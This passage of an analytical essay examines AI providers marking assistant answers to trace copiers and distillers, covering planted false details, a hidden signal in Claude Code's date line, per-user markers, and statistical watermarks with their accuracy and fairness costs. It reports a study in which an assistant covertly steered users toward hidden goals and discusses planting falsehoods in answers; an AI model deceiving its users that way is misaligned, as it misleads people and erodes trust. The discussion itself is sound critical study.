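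The distrust also spread to AI assistants in general. Agreement that AI assistants are honest about what they are trying to do fell from 5.03 before the study to 4.52 at the end in the group without warnings, and from 4.83 to 4.26 in the other group. One company's planted falsehoods could therefore reduce trust in its competitors too. However, every participant talked to a manipulative assistant, so the study had no comparison group to show how much these ratings would have fallen after an honest conversation. Pushing people towards risky investments is also far worse than inventing a lighthouse keeper, so planted falsehoods of that kind may reduce trust less.

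The study also illustrates how hard hidden influence is to spot. When two of the researchers independently labelled the tactics in 100 replies, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An AI classifier barely agreed with them, so the team had to take its labels from the assistant's own record of which tactics it was using. Readers of a marked answer would have no such record.

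Ordinary errors seem to reduce trust more gradually. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid money to use an AI tool that drew diagrams. The average bid was $0.27 among people who had seen it make one error, $0.24 among those who had seen three and $0.21 among those who had seen five. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

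Some people react strongly to a single example. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey of roughly 200 people about errors in which an AI made something up. In the survey, 49% reported no change in their trust, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant one. One participant, who had not known that AI systems invent things, wrote after seeing an example that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". That person had started to doubt old answers as well as new ones. A reader who learned that a provider had been planting markers for years might do the same.

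Invented content may also damage trust more than a factual error does. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, 17.5% of responses to a hallucination expressed distrust of the system, compared with 9.2% of responses to a factual error. Amos Tredwick would look like a hallucination until users learned that the provider had planted him.

A provider might hope to limit the damage by confessing before anyone else finds out. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot kept its credibility when it corrected its own error but lost credibility when a web page or another chatbot made the correction. Participants took the admission as a sign of honesty, although some did not fully regain their earlier trust. Users might not give the same credit to a provider that confessed to planting a name, because it would be admitting a lie rather than a mistake. The reaction to Fable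 5 is mildly encouraging. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for reversing completely within 48 hours and considered the matter mostly solved, though he expected some critics to stay angry.

### Whether some distrust is healthy

If people trust AI answers too much, losing some of that trust could protect them. Smith and colleagues found that warnings cut the assistant's influence by 78%. People who saw them moved 3.3 points towards the assistant's hidden goal on a 100-point scale, while the others moved 15.3 points. People who saw the warnings were still willing to use the assistant, since 40.5% of their messages continued the conversation without resistance.

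A scandal could leave readers with fewer false beliefs than before. Suppose 1,000 details contain 20 accidental errors and one marker, and the news leads readers to check an extra 100 details at random. On average, they will catch about two of the 21 falsehoods, more than the one the provider added. If the assistant makes only one accidental error per 1,000 details, readers will catch an average of 0.2 falsehoods with the same effort and end up with more false beliefs than before.

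This benefit begins only when the deception is discovered, which the provider is trying to prevent. The provider could encourage the same caution honestly by publishing its error rate. The warnings in the experiment also identified which replies to distrust and gave the reasons, whereas someone who learned that a provider had a secret list of markers would not know which replies to distrust or why.

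Another defence is that deceiving wrongdoers can make a service more reliable for everyone else, as decoy computers can help to protect a network. Anthropic made a similar argument for the Fable limits, saying that hidden limits would interfere with fewer honest requests. When the company made the limits visible, it warned that users might see more false alarms, which gives the argument some support. But the secrecy also prevented honest users from confirming that Anthropic rarely applied the limits to them, so the defence could persuade only people who already trusted the company. The decoy tools offered users even less, because they did not make Claude Code work better.

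Mowshowitz also pointed out that every AI company trains its models to avoid some subjects, often in ways that users cannot see. If that is acceptable, hidden limits on AI research look less exceptional. The comparison does not support planting false markers, though, because a false marker gives the reader a wrong answer instead of withholding one.

Planting Amos Tredwick in the history of the lighthouse wouldn't make the rest of it more accurate either. Readers could benefit only indirectly, for example if catching copiers left the provider with more money to improve the assistant.

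## Unequal treatment of users

If catching copiers improves an assistant, every user benefits, but the harm from per-user markers is not spread evenly. A marker can identify one user only if that user's answer differs from everyone else's. When the provider creates that difference by falsifying a detail, whether a user gets a true answer depends on which version they receive. If one user reads that Amos Tredwick kept the lighthouse in 1875 and another reads that Josiah Pell did, the provider has misled at least one of them. If it gave each of 10 million users a different name, it would mislead at least 9,999,999 of them.

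A provider can mislead fewer people by marking only some accounts, but then it has to choose which ones.

### Three ways to choose who gets the error

The provider could choose at random which users receive the marker. Everyone would then have the same chance of reading about Tredwick, and nobody could say that the provider had singled them out. But the users chosen would still get a worse answer than the others, and they would benefit no more from the tracing.

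How evenly marked answers are spread across users depends heavily on how often the provider makes its random selection. Suppose it marks 1% of answers and each user reads 1,000 answers a year. If it makes a new selection for every answer, most users will read between 4 and 16 marked answers. If it selects 1% of accounts once and marks all their answers for the year, those users will read 1,000 marked answers each and the rest will read none.

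A provider could give false details only to accounts it suspects of copying, rather than to users chosen at random. A real copier has little ground for complaint. An innocent suspect has more than a randomly chosen user, because the provider has both misled them and treated them as a wrongdoer. They also have no chance to clear their name, because the false detail appears in what looks like an ordinary answer, whereas a user whose account is blocked knows it and can appeal.

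The remaining option is to give clean answers to people who pay or hold a key, and marked answers to everyone else. People who can't afford the subscription would then get the errors, while subscribers would get the correct history and share any benefit from catching copiers. Companies often sell a cheaper version of a product with features removed, and that can be fair if buyers know what they are missing. A free user can see that a history of the lighthouse is short, but can't see that the name Tredwick was planted in it. The provider would also earn more from subscriptions the more people feared errors in its free answers.

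Charging for clean answers would also fail against distillers, some of whom already pay for access.

### The date marker in Claude Code

In the best-documented case of marking suspects, the marker was not false. In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, Thereallo (2026) describes inspecting Claude Code for privacy reasons and finding a hidden signal in the line that gives the model the date. The line normally reads "Today's date is 2026-06-30." Claude Code could change the punctuation without changing the date.

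The program first checked where it was sending the user's requests. If they went straight to Anthropic, it left the line alone. If the user had set a different address, such as a company's own gateway or a service reselling access to Claude, it checked three more things:

- whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi
- whether the address belonged to a hidden list of domains
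- whether the address contained a keyword linked to a Chinese AI company, such as "deepseek" or "moonshot".

If the time zone was Chinese, the date used slashes instead of hyphens. The other two checks determined which of four nearly identical apostrophes appeared in "Today's". The ordinary one appeared if neither check matched, and the other three indicated a listed domain, a keyword, or both. Two date formats and four apostrophes give eight combinations, or three bits. Anthropic would have received the signal if the intermediary passed the request on unchanged, but not if it answered with another company's model.

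According to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained*, the lists held about 147 domains and 11 keywords. Thereallo's published examples include the domains of Baidu, Alibaba's staff network and several resellers, and one entry covered every address ending in ".cn". Anthropic had disguised both lists so that a simple search of the program's text would not find them. A second researcher, Adnane Khan, confirmed the behaviour in three versions of the program.

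The marker ran for about three months. The Decoder traces it to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026, whose release notes did not mention it. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, called it "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. Shihipar said the team had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the marker for a while. Agentpedia dates the version without it, 2.1.197, to the early hours of 1 July, although *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户* (杨, 2026) gave the planned removal date as 2 July. The public list of changes for 2.1.197 did not mention the removal either.

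#### A fairness complaint without a falsehood

The marker was in the instructions to the model, and the date it gave was correct. Nobody has shown that it changed the answers given to the people it flagged, whereas the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 were designed to weaken answers. People still complained that the marker was unfair. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 objected in *中国用户被针对！Anthropic承认私藏“木马”Claude信任崩塌，网友直呼太可怕* (2026) that Anthropic had not explained why its lists concentrated on Chinese cloud companies, AI firms and resellers. 屠 (2026) noted in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码，官方回应* that the company had neither disputed the technical findings nor explained the secrecy.

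Alibaba put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software and banned staff from using it at work from 10 July, according to *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (AsiaOne, 2026) independently confirms the ban. Security may not have been the only motive. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of distillation, and *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that Alibaba faced legal risks if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms of use.

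On 8 July a Chinese government vulnerability database warned of a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. The warning went further than the published analysis, which found a signal about the time zone and the type of address. Many developers thought the matter trivial. The most popular Reddit thread drew about 1,500 upvotes, but more than a quarter of all votes were downvotes, and Agentpedia reports that the top comment was dismissive.

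Anthropic replied that users in China were never supposed to have the tool (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). This is a good answer to someone in China who complains about losing access, but a weaker answer to a complaint about secret marking, because the lists included gateways and resellers that people in any country could use, and because breaking a regional restriction is different from copying a model. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* found academics and engineers in China who simply preferred Claude for writing code.

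A serious copier could easily escape the marker by changing the computer's time zone or renaming the server. Thereallo therefore thought the marker mostly punished "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". "Punished" may be too strong, since the only known consequence was the marking itself. Who gets caught would matter more if being marked led to a false answer.

### Why most suspects would be innocent

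Even an accurate detector flags mostly innocent people when copiers are rare. As an illustration, suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are copiers. Its detector flags 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That makes 900 copiers and 9,999 innocent users:

share of flagged users who are innocent = 9,999 / (9,999 + 900) ≈ 92%

A flagged user is about 8% likely to be guilty, not 99.9%, because the 0.1% error rate applies to a group of innocent users almost 10,000 times larger than the group of copiers.

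Anthropic reports only that its own classifiers have false-positive rates below 0.1%, so assuming a rate of 0.1% is not pessimistic. The harm would be far greater if that rate applied to each request rather than each user. If every user sent 100 requests and false alarms were independent, each innocent user would have about a 9.5% chance of being flagged at least once, and the detector would flag around 950,000 of them.

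The provider could require a second sign of copying before it acted. If the second test were as accurate as the first and fully independent of it, 810 copiers and about 10 innocent users would remain flagged. But tests for copying are rarely independent. An honest engineer in Shanghai who connects through an address ending in ".cn" would have matched two of the checks in Claude Code because of their location. If half of the innocent users who failed the first test also failed the second, about 5,000 would remain, and 86% of the flagged users would still be innocent.

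Targeting still misleads far fewer people than the alternatives. The table compares the designs on the same hypothetical service, where the random design marks 1% of accounts and, in the paid design, 5% of users pay, including every copier.

| Who receives a false detail | Innocent users misled | Copiers marked |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (a shared marker) | 9,999,000 | 1,000 |
| A random 1% of accounts | 99,990 | 10 |
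| Suspects | 9,999 | 900 |
| Everyone who does not pay | 9,500,000 | 0 |

Targeting suspects would mislead about a tenth as many innocent people as the random design and mark 90 times as many copiers, so on these totals alone a provider should choose it. But the errors would probably fall mostly on particular groups. If all 9,999 innocent suspects came from a group of 100,000 honest users who connect through intermediaries, about one in ten of that group would get false answers, and no other honest users would.

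A high share of innocent suspects is acceptable when the consequence is mild and visible, such as an extra identity check. The check takes each of the 9,999 honest people a minute and lets them clear their names. A false answer harms some of them more and leaves the provider's mistaken suspicion uncorrected.

### Falsehoods that a key removes

Researchers have proposed a way to plant falsehoods that authorised users never see. A 2026 design called AURA protects knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The owner adds plausible false links and attaches an encrypted tag to every entry. Software with the secret key reads the tags and discards the false links before answering a question. A thief who copies the database without the key can't tell which links are false, so an AI system built on the stolen copy gives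 wrong answers.

Separating authorised users from people who have taken the database is much fairer than guessing who looks suspicious. Authorised users get correct answers and benefit from the protection, while those who took the database get the errors. In Cox's terms, the deception has an entrapment structure because it can harm only people who use a stolen copy.

The design can fail on that last condition. Suppose a thief uses a stolen medical database to run a cheap health chatbot. The thief may never read the answers, but patients who had no part in the theft will. The owner could reduce this danger by planting falsehoods that make the database obviously useless, but a thief would then notice sooner and might try to remove them. Mistakes inside the organisation can also expose its own staff to the falsehoods. If a database holds 100,000 true entries and 20,000 false ones, and an employee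 exports it to a spreadsheet without the tags, one in six of the entries colleagues see there will be false.

AURA is also of little use for tracing an assistant's answers. It separates insiders from outsiders, but distillers get answers by opening accounts, just as tourists do. If the provider's app removed Amos Tredwick from the history for every account holder, distillers would see the clean version too. If it removed him only for trusted accounts, the provider would again have to guess who was a copier. And a tourist who had the clean version would copy it into the leaflet, leaving the provider no marker to trace.

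The design works best for a company's internal database, where staff hold the key, outsiders have no right to the contents, and the false entries do not concern anyone's health or safety.

### An answer that identifies its reader

A per-user marker puts the user's privacy at risk even when every word of it is true. Suppose someone asks an assistant about an embarrassing illness and posts part of the answer on a forum under a false name. If the answer contains a pattern unique to that account, and the user doesn't know to remove it, the provider can connect the post to the account, and the payment details may connect the account to a person. An employee who asks whether their company's waste disposal is legal, then sends the answer to a journalist, runs the same risk.

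Markers that differ by user can be used to identify people in ways the provider may not have intended. To catch copiers, the provider has to keep a record of which user received which marker. A court could order the provider to search that record for the source of a leak, or a hacker could steal the record. A watermark shared by all users avoids this problem because it requires no such record.

The date marker carried far too little information to identify one person. Three bits would divide 10 million users into eight groups averaging 1.25 million each. But the code Thereallo published puts the date in the same block of context as the user's email address, when Claude Code has one. A few bits can be sensitive if they indicate something about a named person, such as a possible link to a Chinese AI lab. *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, by the Chinese security firm Antiy,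 argues that time zones, proxy addresses and gateway keywords are also profiling information.

A company can collect a signal for one reason and later use it in other parts of a product in ways that users neither expect nor agree to. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology made this point to Scientific American about the Claude Code feature that detected swearing. A marker meant to catch distillers could likewise be used to find out which customers talk to the press.

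### Readers who cannot check, and writers who look guilty

Random assignment gives everyone the same chance of receiving a false detail, but some people are better able to spot it. If an answer gives a false name for a lighthouse keeper, a local historian may know where to find the staff records, but a schoolchild will not, and a tourist may not read the language they are written in. If 1,000 people receive the false name and each has a 50% chance of catching it, about 500 remain misled. If each has a 5% chance, about 950 do. Equal odds of receiving the false name would therefore leave the second group misled almost twice as often, and that group probably depends more on the assistant.

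People writing in a second language have particular reason to worry about markers, because they often use an assistant to correct or translate their own work. A provider that put markers in that output would be altering a text somebody else wrote. For example, if a Portuguese speaker asked for an English translation of a family history and the provider added a false middle name to make the translation traceable, the mistake would appear under the writer's name, in a language the writer may not read well enough to notice it.

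Statistical watermarks do not introduce such mistakes, but they can still make honest writers look dishonest. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a mark does not prove Claude was the original author of a text, since Claude may only have proofread or translated it. The company offers its detector to certain organisations, including educational ones. A teacher who took the mark as proof of cheating would accuse some students who wrote their own work and only asked for help with the grammar.

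The effect could be large even if the watermark is applied to everyone in the same way. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 students in a year group write in a second language, and that 60% of them use an assistant to correct their essays, compared with 10% of the other 800. If nobody cheats and the detector finds every mark, it will flag 120 second-language writers and 80 others. Second-language writers would then make up a fifth of the students but three fifths of those flagged.

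Detectors that guess from writing style can mistake simple English for AI writing. Simple English alone should not set off a watermark detector more often, so the unfairness there comes mainly from people assuming that Claude wrote a text it only processed. Schools can prevent that by openly allowing language help and asking to see drafts before they accuse anyone. They could also suggest that students ask for a list of corrections and type them in themselves, which would leave much less watermarked text in the essay.

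### The case for a brief, trivial lottery

Unequal treatment is easiest to defend when it is random, trivial and brief. Suppose a provider wants to know how often people repeat what an assistant tells them. For one week, it tells a random 1% of users who ask about a lighthouse the wrong name for the keeper's dog. It keeps no record that could identify them and corrects the answers afterwards. Many people would not be angry about this.

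Randomised experiments already treat people unequally. Doctors randomly choose which patients receive a new drug, and software companies routinely show different users different versions of a page. If unequal treatment were always unfair, these experiments would be unfair too. An experiment can be fairer than the usual alternative, in which a company changes something for everyone without knowing whether the change is harmful.

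Researchers can usually justify giving two groups of patients different treatments because experts don't know which is better, a condition known as equipoise. Neither group is knowingly given the worse treatment. A provider that gives some users an invented name knows that the correct one is better, so the comparison with clinical trials is of limited help. Its experiment is closer to psychological research that deceives participants. Ethics committees generally expect such research to address a worthwhile question that no honest method could answer, carry little risk, and be explained to participants afterwards. Whether participants must also consent beforehand is a separate question.

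The false belief would also last more than a week. To count a leaflet that someone prints four months later, the provider would have to leave its users misled until then.

It also matters who learns from the experiment. A medical trial can help future patients everywhere, provided the doctors publish the result. An AI provider could claim a similar public benefit if it published its study of how facts spread, but not if it kept the result private to protect its business.

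The lottery is also nearly useless for catching copiers, since marking a random 1% of accounts in the earlier illustration reached only 10 of the 1,000. The provider could catch more by marking more accounts or keeping the markers in place longer, but then the marking would no longer be small or brief. Concentrating on suspects would mean the marking was no longer random. The best case for unequal treatment therefore applies to research on how information spreads, where random assignment makes the result informative, and hardly at all to enforcement.

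## Whether true but distinctive markers are acceptable

A provider could avoid lying to its users by using only true markers. In the history of the lighthouse, it would replace the invented keeper, Amos Tredwick, with the true detail of the real keeper's cow in the oil store, or with a hidden pattern in the choice of words. True markers give weaker proof of copying than false ones. Organisations outside AI have used only true markers for years, with some success.

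### Maps, lyrics and a maze for crawlers

Britain's national mapping agency, Ordnance Survey, won a £20 million settlement from the Automobile Association (AA), a motoring organisation, without relying on planted errors. It accused the AA of basing its road atlases and town maps on Ordnance Survey maps. Osborne Clarke's *AA loses way in map dispute* reports that the AA denied the accusation for years before settling in March 2001. Ordnance Survey's evidence was that the AA had copied stylistic features of its maps, such as the width of the roads. The settlement covered more than 500 publications and 300 million printed copies. According to Estates Gazette's *AA map copyright dispute settled*, the AA's owner, Centrica, accepted that the AA had used Ordnance Survey originals as source material.

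Ordnance Survey's *AA copyright breach settlement (FOI231143)* (2023), a reply to a freedom of information request, explains that the agency compared the two sets of maps and found its distinctive styling in the AA's. It also repeats an earlier statement that the agency does not plant mistakes because "it would mislead our customers". In a popular version of the story, however, the agency does plant mistakes, and ACID's *The Insignificant Detail to Catch the Copyists* (2024) lists extra streams and imaginary farm buildings among them.

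The confusion may come from the word "fingerprinting". In the AA case it meant comparing styles, but The Independent used it for deliberate distortions, such as a small London street that a pocket atlas showed slanting the wrong way. The Archaeology Data Service says that Ordnance Survey looks for its own errors in other people's maps. This is consistent with Ordnance Survey's account, since any mapmaker makes some errors by accident.

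Road maps show roads much wider than they really are, so the exact width is a convention and misleads nobody. Ordnance Survey's customers also lost nothing when the agency checked other maps for copying, because it was looking for a style it already used.

The lyrics website Genius went further and planted a marker, though not a false one. Its users transcribe songs, and it noticed that lyrics in Google's search results sometimes matched its own character for character. According to its complaint against Google and the lyrics supplier LyricFind (Genius Media Group, 2019), it responded in August 2016 by making the 2nd, 5th, 13th, 14th, 16th and 20th apostrophes in selected songs curly and the rest straight. Read as Morse code, with curly apostrophes as dashes and straight ones as dots, they spell "REDHANDED". The word takes 22 apostrophes, so choosing each shape by coin toss would produce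 it about once in 4 million attempts.

Late in 2018 Genius put the pattern in 301 songs. Google displayed lyrics for 271 of them, and 116 of those contained the pattern. After the Wall Street Journal reported on the dispute in June 2019, the pattern disappeared from Google's results. Genius then replaced four ordinary spaces in each song with a special space that looks the same, this time spelling "GENIUS". It put both markers in one group of songs and later found some of those songs on Google with the secret marker intact but the publicised one gone.

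Readers lose nothing when an apostrophe is curly. The special spaces might inconvenience them slightly, because some search programs would not match a phrase that contained one. Both markers work only when the song is copied mechanically, because retyping it removes them.

Genius also lost its case when the Second Circuit, a US appeals court, upheld the dismissal of its claims in *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC* (2022). Federal copyright law displaced those claims, and music publishers or songwriters usually own the copyright in lyrics. No court tested whether the copying had happened, and even a very good marker can't create a legal right for its owner.

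The security company Cloudflare used true statements in a case where false ones would have been unusually easy to justify. Its *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes a defence against crawlers that ignore a website's request not to collect its pages. Blocking such a crawler would alert its operator, so Cloudflare leads it through a maze of linked pages written by AI. Cloudflare hides the links from people and shows them only to suspected bots, so a visitor who goes four links deep is very likely to be a machine.

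Cloudflare filled the maze with real scientific facts unrelated to the website, because it did not want to spread misinformation. If falsehoods are too risky on pages meant only for bots, they are even harder to justify in an answer to a tourist. But the maze is an imperfect precedent. An AI wrote the pages, and Cloudflare describes checking them for malicious code but not for factual mistakes. The maze also deceives the crawler's operator, who takes the pages for part of the site, even if every sentence in them is true.

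### How a statistical watermark works

A statistical watermark adds no facts. Claude's is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the SynthID-Text procedure, which software repeats for every token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the model has written "In 1847 the harbour board" and must choose the next word.

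1. The model gives each candidate word a probability, say 60% for "built" and 40% for "erected".
2. The software combines the secret key with the last four tokens to produce a number called a seed.
3. The seed gives every candidate a score of 0 or 1, which looks random to anyone without the key.
4. The software draws two candidates using the model's own probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it picks one at random.

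The full version is a knockout tournament, usually with 30 rounds and new scores in each, but one round shows the principle. If the key gives "built" the higher score, the software chooses that word 84% of the time. If "erected" scores higher, it chooses "built" only 36% of the time. If the scores are equal, the figure stays at 60%. Each word gets the higher score equally often, so "built" still appears 60% of the time on average.

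Anthropic compares its watermark to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their dice rolls from the digits of pi. The moves are as varied as before, but someone who knows pi can tell afterwards where they came from. The company says the watermark would not make Claude describe the weather as "nubilous", because Claude would almost never choose that word without it.

To test a text, the detector uses the key to recalculate the score of each word and takes the average. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. For marked text with one round of scoring, the average is:

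expected score = 0.5 + 0.25 × P(the two drawn words differ)

The formula holds because the higher of two random scores of 0 or 1 averages 0.75 when two different words are drawn, while the score averages 0.5 when the same word is drawn twice. "Built" and "erected" are drawn together 48% of the time, so the expected score is 0.62. Over 400 such choices, the average for unmarked text would typically differ from 0.5 by only 0.025, so 0.62 would stand out clearly. Over 25 choices it would typically differ by 0.1, so 0.62 would be very weak evidence of a marker.

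A provider can strengthen the signal by letting more than two words compete in each match, but this changes the words' average chances of being chosen. Suppose the model gives a wrong drug name a 1% chance. With two competitors, that chance stays at 1% on average, but with five it rises to about 1.7% in a single round, because the wrong name has more chances to enter the match and win on its score. Dathathri and colleagues call the two-competitor version "non-distortionary", and Anthropic's description of its own watermark fits that version.

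The same trade-off affects the use of watermarks against distillers. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained a model on 640,000 watermarked passages and found that it began to produce the watermark. It learned the more distorting watermarks easily and the less distorting ones less well, and further training on ordinary text could remove them. A provider that wanted its watermark to appear in a rival's model would therefore be tempted to distort its answers more.

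### Whether watermarks make answers worse

Google tested the gentle version of SynthID-Text by sending some Gemini users' questions to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then comparing ratings for about 20 million answers. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, both well within what chance would produce. In a separate test, people compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions, and their ratings showed no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities. Anthropic says it also found no effect on Claude's content, creativity or readability in internal tests.

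These results make a large loss of quality very unlikely, but they could miss a small number of serious errors. If the watermark had turned one thumbs-up in 10,000 into a thumbs-down, the rate would have moved by only about 0.01 percentage points. Users can also only rate what they can judge, so someone who reads the wrong name for a lighthouse keeper may still be happy with the answer.

#### Medicine

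Medical text is a harder test, since changing one word can change a diagnosis. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab et al., 2026) tested five kinds of watermark on 18 models, using medical exam questions and questions about medical images. In most cases the models chose the right answer about as often as they did without a watermark. The table shows three models' scores on 2,000 exam questions with SynthID. The detection rates assume a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text.

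| Model | Accuracy, no watermark | Accuracy, gentle version (share detected) | Accuracy, strengthened version (share detected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.2% | 69.5% (91.1%) | 68.8% (100%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 81.5% | 81.2% (48.4%) | 79.3% (99.1%) |
| UltraMedical-70B | 86.6% | 87.0% (67.4%) | 63.1% (99.2%) |

The weaker watermark did little or no harm to accuracy, but the detector missed half of Phi-4's marked answers. Strengthening the watermark hardly affected Gemma's accuracy but ruined that of UltraMedical, a model specialised in medicine. A general-purpose model of the same size stayed accurate, so size does not explain the difference.

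The explanations also got worse in ways the exam scores didn't show. With the strengthened SynthID, the share of Phi-4's answers that reached the right choice but contained at least one fault rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. Invented terms rose from 0.3 to 6.9 per 100 answers, and from 1.5 to about 41 per 100 in Lingshu-7B, a small model that interprets medical images. Across the tests, marked models wrote "pentaprazole" for the stomach drug pantoprazole and "plutonium channels" for potassium channels.

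This complicates the rule about truth. Someone at the provider would have chosen the strength of the watermark, though not the word "pentaprazole". If they knew that the stronger setting produced more invented drugs, they would be accepting falsehoods to get a better marker. The gentle setting largely avoids this problem. At that setting, Phi-4 made confident errors in about 13.7% of its answers, compared with roughly 12% without a watermark and 25% with the stronger one.

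Even a non-distorting watermark preserves the model's probabilities only on average over many keys, and a provider may use one key for months. In the example above, a key that favoured "built" after those four tokens would favour it every time they recurred. Under DipMark, another non-distorting design, Phi-4 still gave right answers with faulty explanations noticeably more often.

An AI, Gemini 3 Flash, judged most of these explanations. A doctor who checked 650 answers agreed well with Gemini on invented terms but only moderately on misused ones. The models tested were also smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may be less affected. *Factuality Beyond Coherence* (Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that watermarks reduced the accuracy of small medical models, but Rieff and colleagues consider its method too flawed to rely on.

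Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and watermarking that reasoning can make the answer less accurate. When Rieff and colleagues put a strong watermark of another type on both the reasoning and the answer, the accuracy of Qwen-3.5-27B fell from 94.6% to 77.1%. When they marked only the answer, accuracy was 94.1%. A provider that wants to trace its answers does not need to mark reasoning that users never see.

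#### Code and short facts

Computer code leaves less room for a watermark, because the next symbol is often the only one that works. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) presents watermarks designed for such cases and reports good detection with little loss of quality. Anthropic says Claude's code generally carries less of the watermark than other writing, and that the watermark can use arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments. Code can also be run, and *SSG* (2026) measures quality by checking whether marked programs still solve the problem. This is a stricter standard than asking readers whether they liked the answer, but no similar test exists for most histories.

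For a short factual answer, the risk and the benefit are both usually small. Anthropic says the watermark does not apply where a different word would be factually wrong. That holds only when the model gives one word nearly all the probability, because the published method works from probabilities and has no separate list of facts. If 1847 and 1874 are about equally probable, the key can affect which year the model gives. The gentle version is still no less accurate on average, since without a watermark an ordinary random number would have determined the year.

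404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care At All* objects that swapping synonyms changes what a sentence means. A "stern" keeper is indeed different from a "cruel" one. But a model that might have written either word would have chosen between them at random even without a watermark, and the article's author concedes that the real complaint is about AI writing in general.

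### How a true example can still do harm

Adding or choosing examples affects readers more than choosing between synonyms does. The cow is a good marker because other writers leave it out, but they may have good reason to. The famous shipwreck may explain why the harbour board built the lighthouse, while the cow explains nothing. In a 200-word history, 40 words about the cow take up a fifth of the space. The provider's wish for rare examples often conflicts with the reader's wish for useful ones.

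A selection of true stories can also give a false impression. Suppose the provider has 20 accurate anecdotes about the keepers, ten that show them as brave and ten that show them as drunk or careless, and it gives each user a random six as a marker. About 14% of users will receive five or six of the same kind, and they will come away thinking that the keepers were heroes or that they were a disgrace. The provider could prevent this by randomly choosing three of each kind. That would reduce the number of possible combinations from 38,760 to 14,400, but a balanced history is worth that modest loss.

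Even when an odd fact is true, repetition can make it seem more important than it is. Suppose, as before, that one independent account in 200 mentions the cow. If 30% of new accounts now draw on the assistant, and half of those keep the story, about 15% of all new accounts will mention it. That is 30 times the old rate, and visitors may start to think of the place as the lighthouse with the cow.

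#### Favoured words in writing and speech

The same can happen to a word. Anthropic notes that AI models use "quietly" more often than one might expect, and people have learned to treat such habits as signs of AI. Nobody planted these words as markers, but they show how widely an assistant's habits can spread. Kobak and colleagues examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025) and found an abrupt rise in words such as "delves" after ChatGPT appeared. They estimated that writers had used AI on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

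Most of that rise probably comes from text that an AI wrote or edited. Speech is better evidence that people adopt the words themselves. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura and colleagues found that speakers in recorded academic talks used words characteristic of ChatGPT, including "delve" and "meticulous", more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT helped to write, so the size of the effect on spontaneous speech is less certain.

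A provider that put a rare word in millions of answers as a marker could change the language a little and bring suspicion on people who had simply picked up the word. Claude's watermark largely avoids this because the favoured word changes with the words before it. Gu and colleagues describe an older design that uses one fixed list of favoured words in every answer. At a typical setting, a favoured word that would otherwise be as likely as its synonym would be chosen over it 88% of the time.

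#### A purpose the reader cannot see

Readers assume that a detail is in an answer because it is relevant or interesting. If the provider included the cow mainly to catch copiers, that assumption is wrong, even though the cow was real. A similar problem arises when a food critic takes money to recommend a good restaurant. The meal may be excellent, but readers assume the critic chose the restaurant only for its food.

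This objection is weaker for a watermark, since hardly anyone would draw a conclusion from "built" rather than "erected". Even so, Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* reports that many Claude users cancelled their subscriptions when they heard about the watermark. Some feared that others would assume an AI had done all their work. They objected to what the mark might reveal, so it didn't help that the marked text was true.

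### A test of equal quality

A better rule than "mark only with what is true" would be that each answer must be as good for its user as the one the provider would have given if it had not wanted a marker. A provider that follows this rule does not make the user worse off for the sake of its own investigation. The rule applies to each user because averages can hide the harm to a person who receives "pentaprazole".

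The invented name Amos Tredwick fails the test, even though most tourists would never notice that it is false. Without a marker, the assistant would have named the real keeper or said that no record survives, and either answer is better.

Whether the cow story is acceptable depends on what the user asks for. A tourist who wants a colourful story may be as happy with it as with any other. An engineer who asks how the lamp worked has no use for it, and a student who asks for the five most important events in the lighthouse's history should not get it as the fifth. The provider would have to check each request before adding the story, and leave it out whenever something else would serve the user better.

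As far as anyone has been able to measure, the gentle watermark passes the test in an ordinary history. A stronger one fails in medicine for at least some models, and a provider should not assume that it would pass elsewhere. Ordnance Survey's road widths pass easily, because the agency would have drawn them that way anyway.

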